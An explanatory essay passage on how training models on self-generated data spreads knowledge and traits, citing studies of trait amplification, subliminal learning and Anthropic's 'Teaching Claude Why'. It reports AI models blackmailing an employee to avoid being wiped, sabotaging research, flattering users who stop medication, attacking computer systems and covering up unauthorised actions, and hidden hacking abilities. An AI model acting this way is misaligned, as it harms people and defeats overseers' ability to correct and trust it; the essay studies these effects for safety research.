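All the training answers in these experiments were true. A model trained on its own guesses about unknown facts would also be practicing answering without knowledge, but most of its answers would be false. Gekhman and colleagues did not test this, but they found three ways to limit the damage from unknown facts: stopping training early, removing those facts from the training set, and replacing their answers with "I don't know". When half the facts were unknown, a model trained with the "I don't know" answers was still right on 61.8% of the questions it answered after long training, though it answered only 56% of all the questions.

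Gekhman and colleagues suspect that the model learns a general habit of giving answers that its knowledge doesn't support. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) points instead to interference between facts that the network represents in similar ways. After a model learned that "Bergadena", an invented name that sounds like a city, was in Greece, it began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Teaching it that "Loc_fcfb42" was in Greece had no such effect, even alongside many similar facts. Both kinds of training should have produced a general habit of guessing, so the comparison favours interference. Self-distillation reduced these mistakes while still letting the model learn the new facts.

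*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a related finding that after a model learns new facts, it becomes more likely to produce the answers to those facts even in unrelated contexts. Its own experiments test different kinds of knowledge and task separately, whereas earlier work had mostly mixed them together.

The claim that self-generated data adds no knowledge fares differently depending on where the facts come from:

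| Source of the fact | What training on the model's text can do | Bearing on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| It follows from what the model knows | Make the model state conclusions it could not state before | No information enters, but the model can answer new questions |
| A document or answer key in the prompt | Store new facts in the weights, usually less completely than looking them up | The model gains knowledge, which comes from the outside source |
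| Neither the model nor the loop contains it | Make a guess more confident | The claim holds |

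## Which values and traits pass through self-generated data?

A model trained on its own outputs can pick up its old habits as well as its knowledge. If self-training mainly selects among behaviours the model already has, developers can strengthen the good ones with little effort, as Bai and colleagues did with 16 written principles. But those behaviours include the model's flaws. If 5% of a model's answers flatter users who are wrong, a copy trained on its unfiltered samples should flatter about as often. A filter helps only if it can detect flattery, and a judge built from the same model may rate flattering answers highly.

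### Repeating the training

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested whether such traits grow over many rounds. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further, like calling a lift that is already on its way. The researchers worked with seven traits: mystical bliss, superstitious faith in luck, hopelessness, sycophancy (flattering and agreeing with the user), contempt for humanity, pessimism about the chipmaker Nvidia's shares, and "misalignment", which here meant giving reckless financial advice. Each run had three steps:

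1. Seeding. The researchers fine-tuned a model on a small set of machine-written examples of one trait.
2. Sampling. The seeded model answered open-ended requests, mostly for advice about work, health and personal dilemmas.
3. Retraining. The researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on those answers. The copy then wrote the data for the next cycle.

GPT-4o-mini rated how strongly each model's answers to 12 test questions showed the trait, on a scale from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a trait as amplified if its score in the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points above the seeded model's. They also tried the loop with freely written documents instead of answers, and with preference training.

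| Training data | Each cycle starts from | What happened to the traits |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to users | The original model | Most faded or held steady, and a few grew |
| Documents | The original model | They grew in 12 of 270 runs |
| Preferences between answers | The original model | They hardly ever grew |
| Preferences between answers | The previous cycle's model | They often grew |

Small changes in the amount of data could reverse the outcome. The luck trait grew with 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 new answers per cycle, but with 26 seed examples it had almost vanished by the sixth cycle. Larger datasets made the results steadier. With 250 or 1,000 answers per cycle, the bliss trait stayed at about the same level, and in some runs it lasted 20 cycles. This suggests that a flaw may also persist without growing when a model trains itself at that scale.

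Roe and colleagues then repeated runs in which a trait had grown. When they kept the same seeded model and changed only the later random draws, the trait grew again in 43 of 170 attempts. When they also retrained the seeded model, it grew in 1 of 170. The second figure understates how often traits grow, because many of the retrained models started with little of the trait. For hopelessness, increasing the seed examples from 14 to 18 raised the seeded model's score from just over 5 to more than 80, so a slightly unlucky training run could leave almost none of the trait to amplify. With the original seeded models, hopelessness grew again in 36 of 60 attempts.

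Models usually became less coherent as a trait grew. One model reached nearly the maximum score for luck while writing little except lucky emojis. The researchers regard this as a partial safeguard, since no company would release such a model. The safeguard is weaker for sycophancy, because models that had become more sycophantic repeated the same forms of praise but stayed fluent on the surface. They praised users for plans such as stopping their medication.

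### Why preference training is the exception

For preference training, Roe and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO). Like SimPO, it learns from a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, but its loss compares the model with an earlier version of itself:

−log σ( β × [ log( p_θ(y_w | x) / p_ref(y_w | x) ) − log( p_θ(y_l | x) / p_ref(y_l | x) ) ] )

where p_ref is the model at the start of the cycle and a larger β keeps the new model closer to it. The preferred response always came from the latest model and the rejected one from the original model. This imitates a company whose users consistently like the newest version best.

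Training a model on its own samples doesn't move it in any particular direction on average, but training on a comparison between two models does. The comparison rewards whatever distinguishes the latest model from the original, which in these experiments was mainly the seeded trait. Suppose the odds of a superstitious answer start at 1 to 9 and each cycle multiplies them by e, or about 2.7. After five cycles that each continue from the last, the odds are about 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. If each cycle instead restarts from the original model, the odds are multiplied only once and the probability stays at about 23%.

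In the continuing version, luck and bliss grew strongly, contempt for humanity grew moderately, and misalignment hardly grew. Judges still found most answers coherent, though sentences became much shorter. Roe and colleagues conclude that amplification comes mostly from continual training. But when they trained a single model repeatedly on its own documents, without restarting it and without preferences, no trait grew significantly. Reliable growth therefore seems to have needed preferences as well as continual training.

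Companies that keep updating one model from user ratings combine the two, and users may well rate agreeable answers highly. Restarting from the original model would prevent most of the growth, but would also discard any improvements the company wanted to keep. The experiments were small, with at most 160 preference pairs per cycle in the main runs and models of up to 70 billion parameters across the whole study, so they don't show how strong the effect would be in a commercial system.

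### Traits in unrelated text

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues found that a trait can pass from one model to another through text that seems unrelated to it. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of numbers. After a program removed everything except correctly formatted numbers, they fine-tuned a student model on the lists, without the instruction about cats. The student was then more likely to name cats as its favourite animal. The effect depended on the teacher and student sharing a starting model, as they normally do in self-training.

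To see how this could happen, suppose one weight in a network affects both how often the model names cats and how often it writes the digit 7. Raising that weight to make the teacher name cats more often also makes 7s slightly more common in its lists. A student with the same network learns to write more 7s by raising the same weight, so it names cats more often too. In a different network, the weight that affects 7s might affect something other than cats.

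The general argument extends the calculation which showed that a model's own samples give it no direction. Let both models start from the same weights, and suppose that acquiring the trait moved the teacher's weights by a small amount εΔ, where Δ is a list with one number per weight. This changes the probability of each response y by a factor of about 1 + ε(Δ · ∇ log p(y | x)). The dot means multiplying matching entries of two lists and adding up the results. Without the trait, the student's average gradient on the teacher's samples would be zero. With it, the average gradient is

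g ≈ ε Σ p(y | x) × (Δ · ∇ log p(y | x)) × ∇ log p(y | x)

and therefore

Δ · g ≈ ε Σ p(y | x) × (Δ · ∇ log p(y | x))²

On average, the student's first step never moves it in the opposite direction to the teacher's change, whatever the prompts are about, because a square cannot be negative. If the teacher acquired the trait by taking a small gradient step on some loss, imitating the teacher's numbers will also lower that loss for the student, or at worst leave it unchanged. If the two models start from different weights, the two factors come from different networks, so their product is no longer a square and can be negative.

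Cloud and colleagues proved a result of this kind. It gives the direction of the first small training step but not how far the trait will spread. The proof also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, but the teacher in the cat-preference experiment was only given an extra instruction in its prompt. That experiment is closer to context distillation, with every visible trace of the prompt filtered out of the data. The proof applies to it only if some small change to the weights would have had much the same effect as the prompt.

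The effect can be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open models. LoRA is a common way of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights W₀ fixed and trains a small addition:

W = W₀ + (α / r) × BA

α sets the size of the addition, and the rank r limits how complex it can be. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts about 65,000.

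In Qwen2.5-7B, a preference for cats passed most strongly at rank 8, and preferences for eagles, owls and wolves at rank 64. Higher and lower ranks weakened the effect, and full fine-tuning removed it. A preference for dolphins didn't pass at any rank, and Llama 3.1 showed no effect for any animal. The result also depended on the system prompt, a standing instruction before the user's message. The table gives the share of answers that mentioned wolves at the best rank in each case. Before training, the share was 8.9%.

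| System prompt in training | Tested with the Qwen prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with the ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | 50.4% | 13.1% | 19.9% |
| None | 2.6% | 19.9% | 19.1% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 1.0% | 13.3% | 97.9% |

The student had mostly linked wolves to the words that appeared in every training example. Most of the effect returned when Nief and colleagues switched the LoRA addition on only while the model processed the word "Qwen", and the effect almost disappeared when they switched it on everywhere except on that word.

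The paper's title overstates its evidence. Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, including whether it uses LoRA. The result is also consistent with the gradient argument, under which the effect can be too small to notice. When all its weights can change, a network may be able to match the teacher's numbers while barely changing what it writes about animals. Even if the effect occurs only with LoRA, it would still matter because many developers use LoRA. Roe and colleagues trained all their models with it.

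A model can learn more from a dataset than a person can see by reading it. Picking out one animal from 64 takes six bits, and 10,000 lists of numbers can hold far more than that. A person reading the lists can't use those bits, but a student that shares the teacher's weights can. A developer who removes flattery from self-generated data by reading it therefore can't be sure that the tendency to flatter is gone too. It is safer to also check which model wrote the text and what traits and instructions that model had at the time.

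### Teaching reasons as well as actions

Developers can use the same process to pass on good behaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop its Claude models from behaving badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI learns from a company's emails that an employee called Kyle is about to have it wiped and is having an affair. Some models blackmailed him.

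Claude wrote nearly all the training text in the main experiments. The researchers first had it write tens of thousands of similar dilemmas and respond to them, then kept the responses in which it behaved well. They also tried giving Claude an extra instruction while it responded, such as to be open about its uncertainty and oppose deception, and removing it before training. In a third dataset, the user rather than the AI faced the dilemma, and the AI gave advice. The table gives the average rate of bad behaviour in three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

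| Training text for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good responses to similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, written with the best extra instruction | About 30 million | 3% |
| More responses written in this way | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on the first set of responses helped surprisingly little, even though the AI behaved well in every one. The responses written with the extra instruction discussed the ethics of the situation more, rather than just passing up the chance to misbehave. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that a model learns more from the reasons for good behaviour than from examples of it.

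To write the advice, Claude Sonnet 4 drafted and improved a user's question, answered it with an instruction to follow Claude's constitution, and then rewrote the answer with the relevant part of the constitution in its prompt. The constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why, was the main outside signal. Without the final rewrite, the rate of bad behaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no training, so moving the dilemma from the AI to the user achieved little by itself. Nearly all the benefit came from answers the model could already write with that text in its prompt, which fits the elicitation account well.

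A flaw can survive filtering if the filter shares it. Selecting responses with the preference model that Anthropic used for reinforcement learning worked worse than using a judge with specific instructions. The researchers think the preference model, like Claude, was bad at recognising good behaviour in these situations.

The researchers also trained base models on machine-written documents about the constitution (blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts) and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. Many of the stories described ordinary but difficult conversations, and none were about blackmail. Training on the documents and stories together cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This part of the training did add knowledge, because the constitution was new to the models. The models learned its contents better from documents than from chats with the same information.

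### How far good behaviour carries over

Training on dilemmas like those in the tests improved the test scores but not the results of separate, broader audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this training, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not. These commercial models also differ in other ways, but the experimental models showed a similar pattern. The experimental model trained on 3 million tokens of advice did best in an audit covering many kinds of bad behaviour. The benefit of the constitution documents also lasted through later reinforcement learning on tasks about avoiding harm.

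As with the preference for wolves, good behaviour seems to depend partly on the AI's name. Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the AI in the scenario was not called Claude. Models trained on the constitution also described their own beliefs differently from "Claude's", and even Claude Opus 4.5 did this.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports much less success with training on documents. OpenAI trained a model on documents about misaligned AIs during midtraining, the stage between pretraining and the training that makes a model an assistant. The model then behaved worse in situations close to those in the documents, but this effect tended to disappear after it learned to reason. In more realistic tests of chat and independent work, it made little difference whether the documents described aligned or misaligned AIs. Later training may partly explain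 why Anthropic's results were different, since Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour and would have reinforced what the documents taught.

Seven months after Kutasov and colleagues published *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic's assessment was also more cautious. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then, Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues showed that training on some texts generalizes much better than training on others, but tested few situations and acknowledged that Claude might still cause harm in other situations.

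### Abilities that ordinary prompts miss

Training that brings out good behaviour can also bring out dangerous abilities. In the discussion under harsimony's post, Branwen gave the example of Codex, a model for writing code. Its training text included security fixes, security tools and programmers' comments about them, so it must have learned a good deal about hacking, though nobody trained it for that. It may usually fail when asked to break into a program. A much larger model would probably do better, partly because it is better at interpreting unusual prompts. But Codex may already have the same skill, and a little training on its own successful attempts might bring it out.

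Branwen writes that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence". Suppose a model produces a working attack once in 1,000 attempts. A safety test of 100 attempts would miss the ability 90% of the time. But 10,000 attempts would contain about ten successes, and a program that runs each attack could pick them out for training.

Training a model to stop showing an ability may not remove the ability. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined public models from which developers had tried to remove dangerous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the tested methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than erase it.

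A developer who wants to know what a model could do after light training therefore has to include such training in the safety tests. Reading the model's answers is not enough and may reveal less over time, since Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. harsimony suggested fine-tuning a model until its performance settles before releasing it, to make sudden changes in use less likely. That would help only with the abilities the fine-tuning covers. For example, fine-tuning Codex until it stops improving at writing ordinary programs would not show how well it could break into them.
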